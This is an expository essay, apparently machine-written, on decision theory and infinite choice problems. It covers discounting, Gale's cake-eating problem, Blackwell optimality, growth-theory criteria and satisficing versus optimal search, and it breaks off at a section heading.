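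The same paper proves that a step counter and one such fact are enough for near-optimal play in every process of this kind whose states we can number. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a much larger family of aims. Each state has a colour, which is a whole number from a finite list, and the player succeeds if the highest colour that she sees infinitely often is even. A step counter and one yes-or-no fact are still enough, however many colours there are, so she needs no extra memory to track which even colour she is aiming for. The same holds for optimal policies where they exist.

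### What discounting repairs

Suppose a player prefers to have her money sooner, with a discount factor of 0.9 per toss. Stopping after n heads is then worth 0.9ⁿ × n/(n + 1). That is 0.45 for one head, 0.54 for two, about 0.547 for three and about 0.525 for four, so the best rule is to stop after three heads. The numbers would be the same if she didn't mind waiting but there was a one-in-ten chance before each toss that the casino would close without paying.

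| Discount factor per toss | Best number of heads | Value at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 9 or 10 | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.939 |
| 0.999999 | 999 or 1,000 | 0.998 |

If a toss takes a few seconds, no one would use a discount factor of 0.9 per toss. A realistic factor would be so close to 1 that she would almost certainly win nothing by following the best rule. Discounting gives her a best time to stop, but one that most people would not find sensible.

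It is also a way of finding near-optimal policies for a player who doesn't discount. The best rule at a factor of 0.999 is to stop after 31 heads, which is worth 31/32, or about 0.969, without discounting. Blackwell had used this idea in 1962 for processes with finitely many states and actions. The abstract of his paper, which the website Celebratio Mathematica reproduces, describes the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one. Peerzada notes that Ornstein's theorem can also be proved in this way. (Some theorists judge policies by average reward per step instead, which brings difficulties of its own.)

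Discounting can fail to create a best time to stop if the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose you could take 3ⁿ dollars after n heads. Each toss would then multiply your average winnings by 1.5, or by 1.35 after discounting at 0.9. Plans to wait for more heads would grow in value without bound, so no policy would be near-optimal. Stopping early would be best only if the discount factor were below 2/3.

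Discounting also fails when the problem doesn't involve time. Suppose you may press one of infinitely many buttons, once, and button n immediately pays 1 − 1/n. Every button pays less than the next, and discounting doesn't change this because the payment is immediate. You can still get within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1 by pressing button 100. In general, if rewards have an upper bound, discounting guarantees near-optimal stationary policies, as Blackwell showed in 1965. It guarantees an optimal policy only under further conditions, such as having finitely many actions in each state.

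### Jacob's Ladder

If you always toss once more, you lose everything with probability 1, although each toss looks like an improvement. In 2016 the philosopher Martin Peterson used a puzzle of this kind, Jacob's Ladder, to build an argument against causal decision theory. Jacob receives an endless series of offers to bet on coin tosses. Each bet looks worth taking, but if he takes them all, he loses his stake with probability 1. Peterson concluded that we should reconsider how much such arguments prove, not that we should give up the theory.

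Bales replies that Jacob's case doesn't involve the foreseeable, avoidable and uncompensated loss that such an argument needs. If Jacob is certain he will take every later bet, he knows that betting now leads to ruin, so under the theory he should refuse. If he isn't certain, he can't foresee that he will lose, because that depends on choices he hasn't yet made. If we treat those choices as chance events, he may be right to be uncertain, but then he also has a real chance of stopping in time with a gain, which can justify the risk. Bales adds that supposing Jacob revises his predictions about himself as he deliberates doesn't help the critic, since he must still end up either certain or uncertain.

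This reply is stronger here than it would be for Eve. Each slice of the apple is worth taking whatever she does later, but another toss is worth nothing to a player who will never stop. A player with n heads who tosses again can't expect more than 2ⁿ, even if she is sure to stop at some point. Stopping now gives her n/(n + 1) of that, so she should toss only if her chance of ever stopping is greater than n/(n + 1). That is 75 per cent with three heads and 90 per cent with nine. A player who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she would never stop should therefore take the money by the ninth head.

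Someone who trusts herself completely has no such reason to stop. Like the owner of the wine, she can't both always choose what is best and always predict her choices correctly. If she keeps tossing because she trusts herself to stop, her trust is mistaken.

Bales would say that her mistake lies in her beliefs, not in the theory. But a critic can still ask for a theory that works for someone who knows she follows it. Causal decision theory gives such a player no number of heads at which to stop. She can pick a number herself if the casino lets her write it down before the first toss and ends the game when she reaches it. She then has no later choices to predict, and if she writes 99, she is within a cent of the ceiling.

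## Sharing a cake over endless days

Suppose a woman will live forever and owns one cake that never goes stale. Unlike a player in the doubling game, she risks nothing by waiting. Each day she decides how much of the cake to eat. If the whole cake counts as 1, eating an amount c in one day is worth the square root of c to her, so a quarter of the cake is worth 1/2 and a hundredth is worth 1/10. She doesn't mind whether a pleasure comes sooner or later.

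Eating the whole cake today is worth 1. Eating four equal slices over four days is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2, and eating a hundred over a hundred days is worth 10. In general, n equal slices are worth n × √(1/n) = √n. This has no upper limit, so she can always do better by eating thinner slices over more days. But as the slices get thinner, her plan approaches eating nothing on any day, which is worth 0. The value is therefore discontinuous at infinity, as it was with the wine.

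The mathematician David Gale introduced the problem in a 1967 paper on economic growth. Economists often treat the days as generations and the cake as a nonrenewable resource, such as an ore.

### Why no plan is best

The woman can cut unequal slices. She might eat half of what is left each day, or fast for a year and then feast. Gale (1968), in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development*, gives a short argument about any two neighbouring days with unequal slices, and it covers every plan.

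If a plan has slices of different sizes a and b on two of its days, replacing both with their average raises the combined value of those days from √a + √b to 2√((a + b)/2). The square of the old value is a + b + 2√(ab), and the square of the new one is 2a + 2b. The difference between the squares is a + b − 2√(ab) = (√a − √b)², which is positive because a and b differ. For example, slices of 0.36 and 0.04 are worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, while two slices of 0.2 are worth about 0.894. The change uses no extra cake and doesn't affect the other days.

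So a best plan would have to give every day the same slice. But any fixed slice eventually finishes the cake (a thousandth a day lasts a thousand days), leaving nothing for later days. The only plan that treats all days equally is to eat nothing, and eating any cake at all is better than that.

The argument depends on smaller slices being worth more per unit of size. If a slice were worth exactly its size, every plan that finished the cake would be worth 1, and all these plans would tie for best.

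Even if the total value has a ceiling, there is still no best plan. Suppose a slice of size c is worth c/(1 + c) instead. Smaller slices are still worth more for their size, so the averaging argument works as before. But no slice is now worth more than its size, so no plan can total more than 1. Cutting the cake into n equal slices is worth n/(n + 1), the same as planning to stop after n heads in the doubling game. The woman can get within 0.01 of the ceiling by spreading the cake over 99 days, but she can't reach it. With the square root there is no ceiling, so she doesn't have a near-optimal plan either.

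Adding up the value of all the days doesn't even rank the plans properly. If her slices are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, with the first about 0.61 of the cake, the values of the days are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Many plans have an infinite total, including some that are plainly worse than others. Economists and mathematicians have proposed several other ways to compare endless streams of reward.

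### Discounting and long-run averages

Suppose the woman discounts value by a factor of 0.9 per day. Under the best plan, she can't gain by moving a crumb from today to tomorrow. An extra crumb adds value in proportion to 1/√c on a day when she eats c, so 1/√(today's slice) must equal 0.9/√(tomorrow's slice). Tomorrow's slice is therefore 0.81 times today's, and the first slice must be 0.19 for all the slices to add up to 1. Each day she eats 19 per cent of what is left, and her discounted total is 1/√0.19, or about 2.29.

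Every discount factor below 1 gives a best plan in the same way, but the plans differ greatly.

| Discount factor per day | Share of the remaining cake eaten each day | Discounted total | Day on which she passes the halfway point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1.99% | 7.09 | 35 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 22.4 | 347 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0002% | 707 | 346,574 (after about 949 years) |

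As the discount factor approaches 1, the slice for each day shrinks towards nothing, so in the limit the cake is never eaten. That limit is no use as a plan for a woman who doesn't discount at all.

The *long-run average* criterion ranks plans by the limit, as T grows, of their total value over the first T days divided by T. The highest total value she can get over T days is √T, from T equal slices, so her average is at most 1/√T. This bound is 0.01 after 10,000 days and approaches zero as T grows. Every plan therefore has a long-run average of zero, so the criterion ranks them all as equally good, including throwing the cake away.

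### Comparing running totals

In 1965 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker brought a finer criterion into growth theory, one that compares the running totals of two plans. One plan *overtakes* another if, from some day on, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. It is at least as good as the other if any shortfall in its running total shrinks toward zero. A plan is maximal under this criterion if no other plan overtakes it.

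This criterion can rank two plans whose totals are both infinite, but under it the cake has no best plan, or even a maximal one, because every plan loses to another. For example, replacing slices of 0.36 and 0.04 with two slices of their average size puts the new plan about 0.094 ahead from the later of the two days onwards. Brock (1968), in *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs in von Neumann Growth Models*, makes this point about Gale's example.

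Even when the criterion can rank two plans, the ranking can be strange. For example, it ranks the plan whose slices are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on above the best plan for a discount factor of 0.999. Without discounting, the 0.999 plan has a total of about 44.7. Its running total is ahead on day 100 and stays ahead for more than 10²² years. The other plan then passes it, because its total grows without limit. Someone who really doesn't care when her pleasures come has to accept this ranking, but it shows how little any finite stretch of time matters under the criterion.

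### Best for every discount factor close to 1

In 1962 Blackwell suggested a way to use discounting without picking a discount factor. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if, for some number below 1, it is best for every discount factor between that number and 1. Someone who cares a great deal about the future could follow such a policy without deciding exactly how much they care.

The cake problem has no Blackwell optimal plan, because each discount factor has exactly one best plan and no two factors have the same one. For example, eating 1.99 per cent of the remaining cake each day is best at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.991.

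Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists when a decision process has finitely many states and actions. The cake problem has infinitely many of both, because any amount of cake can be left and the woman can eat any part of it. Both become finite if the cake consists of crumbs that she can't divide. With just two halves, eating both today is worth 1, and eating one today and one tomorrow is worth 0.707 plus 0.707 times the discount factor. The second plan is better when the factor is above 0.414, so it is Blackwell optimal.

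With a hundred crumbs, the natural plan is to eat one a day for a hundred days. To improve on it, she would have to move the last crumb to the first day. A second crumb on the first day adds about 0.041, while a crumb on the hundredth day is worth 0.1 times the discount factor to the 99th power. Moving the crumb helps only if the factor is below about 0.9911, so for every larger factor, one crumb a day is best.

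| Crumbs in the cake | Best plan for factors close to 1 | Total without discounting | Factor above which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | one a day for 2 days | 1.41 | 0.414 |
| 100 | one a day for 100 days | 10 | 0.9911 |
| 1,000,000 | one a day for a million days | 1,000 | 0.9999991 |

As the crumbs get finer, the threshold approaches 1 and the best plan again approaches eating nothing, so in the limit the cake is left uncut.

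The proof of Blackwell's theorem starts from the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many stationary policies that don't choose at random. For any discount factor, one of them is best. Each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, and two such functions either coincide or cross only finitely many times. So there is a last crossing before 1, and the policy that is best just after it stays best for every larger discount factor below 1. The discount factors therefore fall into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. The policy that is best near 1 also has the best long-run average. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recalls the division into intervals before extending the idea to agents who care about risk.

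### Between the average and Blackwell's criterion

The average ignores any finite gain, while Blackwell optimality counts every gain. In 1969 Arthur Veinott introduced a series of criteria between the two, numbered −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Criterion d takes the discounted value of a policy minus that of a rival and divides it by (1 − discount factor) raised to the power d, so a larger d magnifies smaller differences. A policy is *d-sensitive optimal* if, against every rival and from every state, this quantity has a lower limit of at least zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

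For the cake of a hundred crumbs, the criterion at d = −1 compares long-run averages, and every plan ties at zero. At d = 0, it compares what is left when the averages are equal, which here is the undiscounted total. Only plans that spread the crumbs over a hundred different days reach the maximum of 10, and any hundred days will do. At d = 1, delay also matters, so only the plan that starts today and skips no day meets the criterion. That plan is Blackwell optimal, and in general Blackwell optimal policies are those that meet the criterion at every d.

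Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, show that in a finite process a fairly low level of sensitive optimality guarantees Blackwell optimality. For rewards of a given size, that level grows no faster than about the square root of the number of states.

They mainly study the threshold itself, because anyone who knows a number above it can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with that number as the factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) develops this approach. However, the known methods for discounted problems take longer as the factor approaches 1, and the threshold can be extremely close to 1. In the hard examples that Allamigeon and colleagues cite, 1/(1 − threshold) grows like 2 to the power of a third of the number of states, which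 is about a million at 60 states. Their improvement comes from comparing only policies that differ in a single state, whereas earlier work compared every pair. No known method for finding Blackwell optimal policies is guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

A single discount factor can also work for several problems at once. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the largest threshold in a finite collection of problems, which is still below 1. This too depends on the collection being finite. For cakes of two crumbs, three crumbs, four crumbs and so on, the thresholds approach 1, so no single factor below 1 is high enough for all of them.

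### When the chances themselves are uncertain

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent knows the chances of moving from one state to another. But a doctor choosing treatments may know only that the chance of recovery lies in some range. In a *robust* decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible chances and judges each policy by the chances in that set that are worst for it.

Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, show that a robust process can lack a Blackwell optimal policy even when it has finitely many states and actions. When the probabilities can take any value in a range, the worst case can shift continuously as the discount factor changes, and the value of a policy need no longer be a ratio of polynomials. Which of two policies is better can then change infinitely often as the discount factor approaches 1, so no policy stays best even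 though there is a best one at every discount factor.

They assume that the range for each action in each state is separate from the others. Some policy that needs neither memory nor randomness then still has the best worst-case average. It also comes within any tolerance of the best reward per step once the discount factor is close enough to 1, but this guarantee is weak, since every plan for the uncut cake would meet it. If the ranges are also *definable*, which means roughly that simple enough functions describe them, the values can't oscillate forever and a Blackwell optimal policy exists. The ranges people use in practice usually contain all the probabilities within some distance of an estimate, and they are nearly always definable.

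The problem is worse when the uncertainty about different actions is linked, as when the effects of two drugs depend on the same unknown feature of a disease. Then there may be no policy with the best average, and any that exists may have to depend on what has happened so far. A Blackwell optimal policy may not exist even when the set of possible probabilities has a simple shape with flat sides.

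### Economies with and without a best plan

Growth theorists met the same difficulties when they asked how much a society should save. Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge, studied the question in 1928. He did not discount the welfare of later generations because he thought doing so was indefensible. He measured how far each year falls short of the best conceivable year, which he called bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall.

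Suppose a community has 2 tonnes of grain, and whatever it plants doubles by the next year. Eating c tonnes in a year is worth c/(1 + c), so bliss, the upper limit, is 1. If the community ate one tonne every year and planted the other, each year would fall 1/2 short of bliss, and the shortfalls would add up to infinity. The best plan is to eat about 0.17 tonnes in the first year, 0.66 in the second, 1.34 in the third and 2.31 in the fourth, with 1 + c growing by a factor of √2 each year. The shortfalls then add up to about 2.91, the smallest possible total.

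This economy has a best plan only because the value of a year has a ceiling. If a tonne eaten were always worth 1, the community would gain by postponing every meal, just as a safe charitable fund gains by waiting. Gale reports that in one-good economies like this, where planting a little more always adds more to the harvest than the extra amount planted, a best plan exists exactly when the value of a year has a ceiling. The cake has no best plan even with a ceiling, as the version with c/(1 + c) showed, because uneaten cake doesn't grow.

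Gale proved that an economy with many goods has a best plan in the overtaking sense if the value of what it does in a year is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different ways of running the economy is always worth more than the average of their values. *A Note on Optimal Development in a Multi-sector Nonconvex Economy* (Majumdar and Peleg, 1992) describes his result as the existence of a "Ramsey-Weizsacker optimal programme". Gale's result doesn't cover the cake, because storing is also an activity and the woman is indifferent to how much she stores. She could keep the whole cake forever, or half of it, or none, and each of these steady states is worth 0 a day.

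Charging for storage breaks the tie. Suppose a slice of size c is worth c/(1 + c), and the woman pays rent on her larder at a rate of 0.01 a day for a whole cake and less for part of one. The only best steady state is then an empty larder. She should eat about 11 per cent of the cake on the first day, a little less on each day after that, and finish it on the nineteenth day. Rent would also give the owner of the wine a reason to finish it.

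Brock weakened Gale's condition, proving that an economy with only one best steady state has a maximal plan if a few mild conditions hold. He also used an economy with one good to show why he couldn't promise a best plan. We can think of it as a farm whose workers can spend a year growing, which turns one unit of stock into two and brings no enjoyment, or feasting, which turns two units into one and is worth 1. If the farm starts with 1.5 units and the workers split their time equally between the two, the stock stays at 1.5 and every year is worth 1/2.

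Alternatively, they can spend two thirds of the first year feasting, a sixth growing and the rest idle, which leaves one unit. After that, they alternate a year of growing with a year of feasting.

| Year | Running total, steady plan | Running total, alternating plan | Lead of the alternating plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.667 | 0.167 |
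| 4 | 2 | 1.667 | −0.333 |

The lead switches between the two plans every year forever, so neither is at least as good as the other. The steady plan is maximal but not best, like either choice facing the man torn between his cause and his family. According to Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, Bezalel Peleg pointed out in 1973 that the farm in this example has no best plan.

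With a discount factor of β, the farm's steady plan is worth (2β − 1)/(6(1 + β)) more than the alternating plan, which is a positive amount for every β above 1/2. The steady plan also beats every other plan at those factors, so it is Blackwell optimal. Fabbri and colleagues found similar behaviour in a continuous-time economy with two kinds of capital. If the economy starts close to its steady state, one endlessly repeating cycle is best at every small enough positive discount rate. With no discounting, there is no best plan from any of these starting points.

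### Choosing a criterion because it gives an answer

The criteria disagree about each of these problems, sometimes about whether there is a best plan and sometimes about which one it is.

| Criterion | Uncut cake | Cake of 100 crumbs | Farm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting at 0.9 | 19% of the rest each day | several crumbs a day at first | steady plan |
| Long-run average | every plan ties | every plan ties | steady and alternating plans tie |
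| Overtaking | no best plan | one crumb on each of any 100 days | no best plan |
| Blackwell optimality | no best plan | one crumb a day, starting today | steady plan |

In the column for the uncut cake, only discounting singles out a plan, but adopting it for that reason changes the question. The woman said she didn't mind when her pleasures came. The 19 per cent plan has her eating less than a billionth of the cake on day 100, which suits someone who cares much less about later days. If the days are generations, the plan gives almost everything to the first few.

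In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans argues that we can't choose an objective on ethical grounds first and only then ask what is feasible. Someone who tries may end up searching for a "nonexistent optimum", or may adopt a principle and then dislike what it recommends. On this view, if a criterion identifies no best way to share the cake, that is a good reason to reconsider the criterion.

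Koopmans is right that we often discover what a principle means by seeing what it recommends. But this supports revising the principle only if we can accept the revised version for its own sake. If a thief has a one-in-ten chance of stealing the cake each night, a factor of 0.9 describes the woman's situation, and the 19 per cent plan is the answer to her original question. Without a thief, that factor misrepresents what she wants.

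Planners who refuse to discount can still be tempted to get the result they want, by adjusting the value of consumption instead of the discount rate. The economist Geir Asheim and a co-author found that, in three standard kinds of economy, a suitable function for the value of consumption can make any plan the unique best one without discounting, as long as the plan wastes nothing and consumption never falls. They also found that treating generations equally leaves some plans maximal in productive economies, which is some comfort to people who favor equal treatment.

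Blackwell's criterion offers a partial check on whether a plan depends too much on discounting. For the cake of a hundred crumbs, every discount factor above 0.9911 gives the same plan, so a woman who barely discounts can use any of them without settling which is right. For the uncut cake, every change in the factor changes the plan, so the recommendation depends entirely on a number she had no reason to choose. Even with the crumbs, under the criterion she should start today, although she didn't mind when she started. A critic could say this changes the question slightly, but it only breaks a tie between plans she already considered equally good.

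The woman with the uncut cake would do better to look for a fact that the problem left out. If she can't taste a slice smaller than a thousandth of the cake, she should eat a thousandth a day for a thousand days, for a total value of about 31.6. She doesn't need to discount later days, and she can check the limit by tasting a smaller slice.

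## Searching when another look always costs something

Unlike the woman with the cake, who can survey all her plans before she starts, someone looking for a house or a job finds the options one at a time, and finding each one takes time or money. Taking the first option that is good enough is easier to defend here, because holding out for the best may take more time or money than it is worth.

### Simon's acceptance price

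Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything higher as satisfactory. Simon considers the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. One of his answers is that the seller may never have both offers at once. If he has to accept or reject each offer before he hears the next, he needs only an acceptance price. Psychologists call such a standard an *aspiration level*.

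The standard can change during the search. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in until he accepts one, without ever calculating a probability. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, reports that nearly all the dealers in a study of online used-car sales similarly set a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at one dealership could therefore have different prices because one had been there longer.

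The search can also take place in the chooser's head. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves. Simon looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, which cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. In a 1956 follow-up article, he introduced the word "satisficing" and described an organism with very limited mental powers that keeps itself alive by a rule of this kind.

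### Two reasons to stop

A satisficer stops at the first good enough option. In Schmidtz's formulation, an optimiser stops when the chance of finding a better option, times the utility of finding it, is less than the cost of searching further.

"The utility of finding it" has to mean the gain over what she already has. Suppose she has found a flat worth 70 to her, and the next viewing costs 3 and has a one-in-ten chance of turning up a flat worth 90. The expected gain is a tenth of 20, or 2, so she should stop. If she used the full 90 instead, she would get 9 and keep looking, at an expected loss of 1.

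The satisficer and the optimiser may stop at the same flat, but the satisficer needs to know what she wants, while the optimiser needs to know what else is available and what it costs to look. Schmidtz suspects that we have more reason to satisfice when our goals are concrete, and more reason to optimise when we know a lot about the alternatives. He adds that a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may reasonably conclude that she set her standard too low, and raise it. Her standard therefore depends partly on a guess about the market.

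### The best rule when every look costs the same

Suppose each look costs a fixed amount and shows the searcher one option, whose value doesn't depend on the others. She knows how often each value occurs and can always go back to an earlier option. The expected improvement over a value r is the average amount by which the next option exceeds r, counting zero when it doesn't. It shrinks as r rises.

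The *reservation value* r is the value at which the expected improvement from another look equals the cost of looking. If her best option so far is worth less than r, the expected improvement exceeds the cost. If it is worth r or more, no further look will have an expected improvement greater than its cost, because her best option never gets worse. She should therefore accept the first option worth at least r.

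Suppose the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a look costs 0.02. The next option beats one worth r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected improvement is (1 − r)²/2, which equals 0.02 when r is 0.8.

| Accept the first option above | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Average cost | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
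| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.067 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2 | −1.005 |

The best rule leaves her with 0.8, which is the reservation value. What the whole search is worth to her before she starts always equals the reservation value, because an option is worth accepting exactly when it is at least as good as starting the search again.

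If looks were free, the reservation value would be 1. She would have no chance of finding an option worth exactly 1, so she would search forever. A fixed cost per look gives her a point at which to stop, as the one-cent charge did for the endless upgrades.

Artinger and colleagues credit Simon with the first model of this kind, in the appendix to his 1955 article. George Stigler popularized the subject among economists in 1961. Simon thought real sellers could seldom use the model because they would need almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers.

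### When great finds are too common

Now suppose that values have no upper limit, and that an option is worth more than x with probability 1/x², for any x from 1 upwards. This is a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent 2. One option in a hundred is worth more than 10, and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100. The next option beats r with probability 1/r², and when it does, it beats r by r on average, so the expected improvement is 1/r. If a look costs 0.01, the reservation value is 100.

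She needs 10,000 looks on average to find such an option, at an average total cost of 100. The option she accepts is worth 200 on average, so her average gain is 100. But about 22 per cent of the time, she spends more on looking than the option turns out to be worth. Giving up partway wouldn't help, because she can't recover the money she has spent and the next look is still worth its cost.

The smaller the exponent, the more common the great finds and the longer the search.

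| Tail exponent | Reservation value | Average number of looks | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.07 | 354 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 40,000 | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 1.2 | 31 trillion | 16 quadrillion | 156 trillion |
| 1 or less | none | the search never ends | no limit |

At one look per second, the search takes 93 days at an exponent of 1.5 and about 495 million years at 1.2, so anyone following the rule at 1.2 would die before accepting anything.

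At an exponent of 1, an option is worth more than x with probability 1/x. The possible gains between r and 2r add about 0.69 to the expected improvement over r, those between 2r and 4r add another 0.69, and so on without end, so the expected improvement is infinite whatever she has already found. Another look always seems worth its cost, so she keeps searching and never accepts an option.

She could set a standard anyway. If she accepts the first option worth more than 1,000, she needs 1,000 looks on average, which take 10 off her total, and she gets at least 1,000. If she holds out for a million, she loses 10,000 on average and gets at least a million. Each higher standard leaves her with more, so choosing a standard is like naming a number of good days and giving up one per cent of them.

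Costs therefore turn satisficing into a form of optimising only if great finds are rare enough or there is a limit on what she can use. Suppose anything above 1,000 is no more useful to her than 1,000. The reservation value at an exponent of 1 is then about 990. The limit determines almost all of that standard, since the cost of looking lowers it by only about 10.

### Deciding how long to decide

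Working out the best place to stop takes effort too. Schmidtz's example is toothpaste. We could compare brands until another comparison was no longer worth the effort, but we would have to search for that point too. Finding it may require information, such as the chance of finding a better brand, that isn't worth gathering for toothpaste. Artinger and colleagues cite the economist John Conlisk for the general problem that if calculation takes effort, so does calculating how much to calculate, and so on without end.

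The regress often matters little in practice, because the stakes can fall at each step. In the first example, a searcher who guesses a standard of 0.7 when the best one is 0.8 loses about 0.017 on average, less than the cost of one look. She therefore has almost nothing to gain from working out the best standard, and even less from deciding whether to work it out.

With Pareto values and an exponent of 2, however, a wrong standard can greatly reduce what she ends up with. Accepting anything above 50 leaves her with 75 on average instead of 100, and holding out for 200 leaves her with an average of zero. She also can't easily check her estimate of how common great finds are, because there is a 99 per cent chance that her first hundred looks will turn up nothing worth more than 100.

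The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood tries to stop the regress in a different way in *The Predicament of Choice* (2017). He starts from the fact that nobody can think of every option, or choose an option she hasn't thought of. An agent can be irrational by deciding too quickly or by wasting time looking for more options when she already has enough. He proposes that a rational agent needs a background sensitivity to whether searching further has greater expected value than deciding at once. Every rational decision would then depend on mental dispositions that work without the agent's awareness.

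This ends the regress, since someone who senses that she has looked enough hasn't made a further decision that needs its own justification. It also makes her rationality depend on how good that sense is. Practice seems to improve it, and Artinger and colleagues report that people who can learn from experience come close to the best stopping rule. But practice requires feedback, and a searcher whose best finds come once in ten thousand looks will get very little.

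### Choosing from a list that never ends

The reservation rule doesn't guarantee that a search will end. In the first example, the chance of still searching after fifty looks is about one in 70,000, and it shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, study choosers who must always finish. The options come from a finite set and appear one by one in an infinite list, with repeats allowed. A chooser follows a stopping rule, in their strict sense, if she settles her choice after finitely many items on every possible list.

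They prove that if such a chooser always stops eventually, there is a single number, say 20, such that she never needs more than 20 items on any list.

To see why, suppose there is no such limit. Then for every number n, there is a list on which she needs more than n items. This gives infinitely many lists but only finitely many options, so infinitely many of these lists must begin with the same option. Infinitely many of those must also agree on the second item, and so on. Together, these shared items form a list on which she never settles her choice, but we assumed that she settles on every list.

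The proof needs a finite set of options. If the items could be any whole numbers, she could read the first number n, look at n more items and take the largest number she has seen. She would always finish, but no fixed number of looks would be enough for every list.

Bhardwaj and Chatterjee also show that a chooser who must always finish can't always get the best option on the list. Suppose she prefers x to y, and the list so far is y, y, y. If she stops and takes y, an x may come next. If she keeps looking for x and the list contains only y, she never finishes. If x first appears in position 10 on one list, 100 on the next, 1,000 on the next and so on, each list matches the all-y list for longer than the one before. The best choice is x on every one of these lists, but it jumps to y on the all-y list. The owner of the wine faced a similar jump. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that a computer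 can carry out a non-constant rule for choosing from these lists only if the rule has no such jumps.

Unlimited memory doesn't help. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee compare a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with as much memory as it needs, with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. The automaton can make any choice on these lists that the Turing machine can, because a limit on how many items matter also limits how much there is to remember.

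A satisficer can always finish if she sets a limit on her search as well as a standard. She takes the first item within the limit that meets the standard, or the best she has seen if none does. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee give conditions under which a person's choices fit this procedure. For example, replacing one unsatisfactory item with another must not make her look further. Suppose there is no option she always takes when she sees it. If she stops at the third item when it is x or y, but otherwise takes the fifth, she fails this test. The satisficer picks the best item within her limit if only the top option meets the standard, and the first item she sees if every option does.

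### How people stop

It is hard to tell from a final choice how someone searched, so Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin (2011) recorded choices as they changed. According to Artinger and colleagues, participants had to work out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers and indicate which one they preferred at any given moment. Their rewards depended on their choices. They moved from lower-value to higher-value options, which suggests that they examined them one at a time. They stopped when they found one that met their standard.

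A satisficing model described this behaviour best, but an optimiser with a reservation value would also stop at the first option above a fixed level. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to change the cost of looking or the spread of values and test whether people's standards move as the optimal rule requires.

Other studies that Artinger and colleagues review show simpler methods at work:

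- Xavier Gabaix and colleagues compared a task with three options, each with one feature, and a task with eight options and nine features each. Participants weighed stopping now against stopping after one more look, in both tasks. Computing the best strategy for the larger task is practically impossible.
- Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked people's eyes as they chose among brands of instant noodles. A model in which shoppers have a separate standard for each feature predicted the data much better than one based on expected utility. Shoppers who found a brand that met every standard checked it again and then stopped looking.
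- Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs tested six models of when taxi drivers end their shifts. Most drivers stopped after a fixed number of hours or a fixed income. Since hourly earnings were barely predictable, drivers would have had little to go on if they had tried to work longer on good days.

In the *secretary problem*, an employer sees applicants in random order, must accept or reject each one immediately, and wants the very best. With a hundred applicants, her best plan is to reject the first 37 and then take the next one who beats them all. Participants in experiments usually stop sooner, so they seem to search too little. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller suggest that participants may want a good applicant, not only the best one, and that goal calls for a shorter search.

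Offering more options can also make people less likely to choose any of them, which psychologists call choice overload. In *Rational Choice Overload*, de Lara and Dean (2024) show that this never happens to a searcher who knows the odds and faces the same cost for each look. If her default is worth less than the reservation value, she keeps looking, and a longer list can only improve her chance of finding something better. Choice overload can occur if she has to learn the odds, if each look costs more than the last, or if she must fix her search plan in advance.

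In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2025) give another explanation. Their searcher tries to minimize the greatest regret she could feel afterwards. More options give her more reason to fear examining the wrong ones, so she often becomes more likely to take none. They suggest that recommendations could reduce this fear and encourage her to search.

### When a simple standard does better

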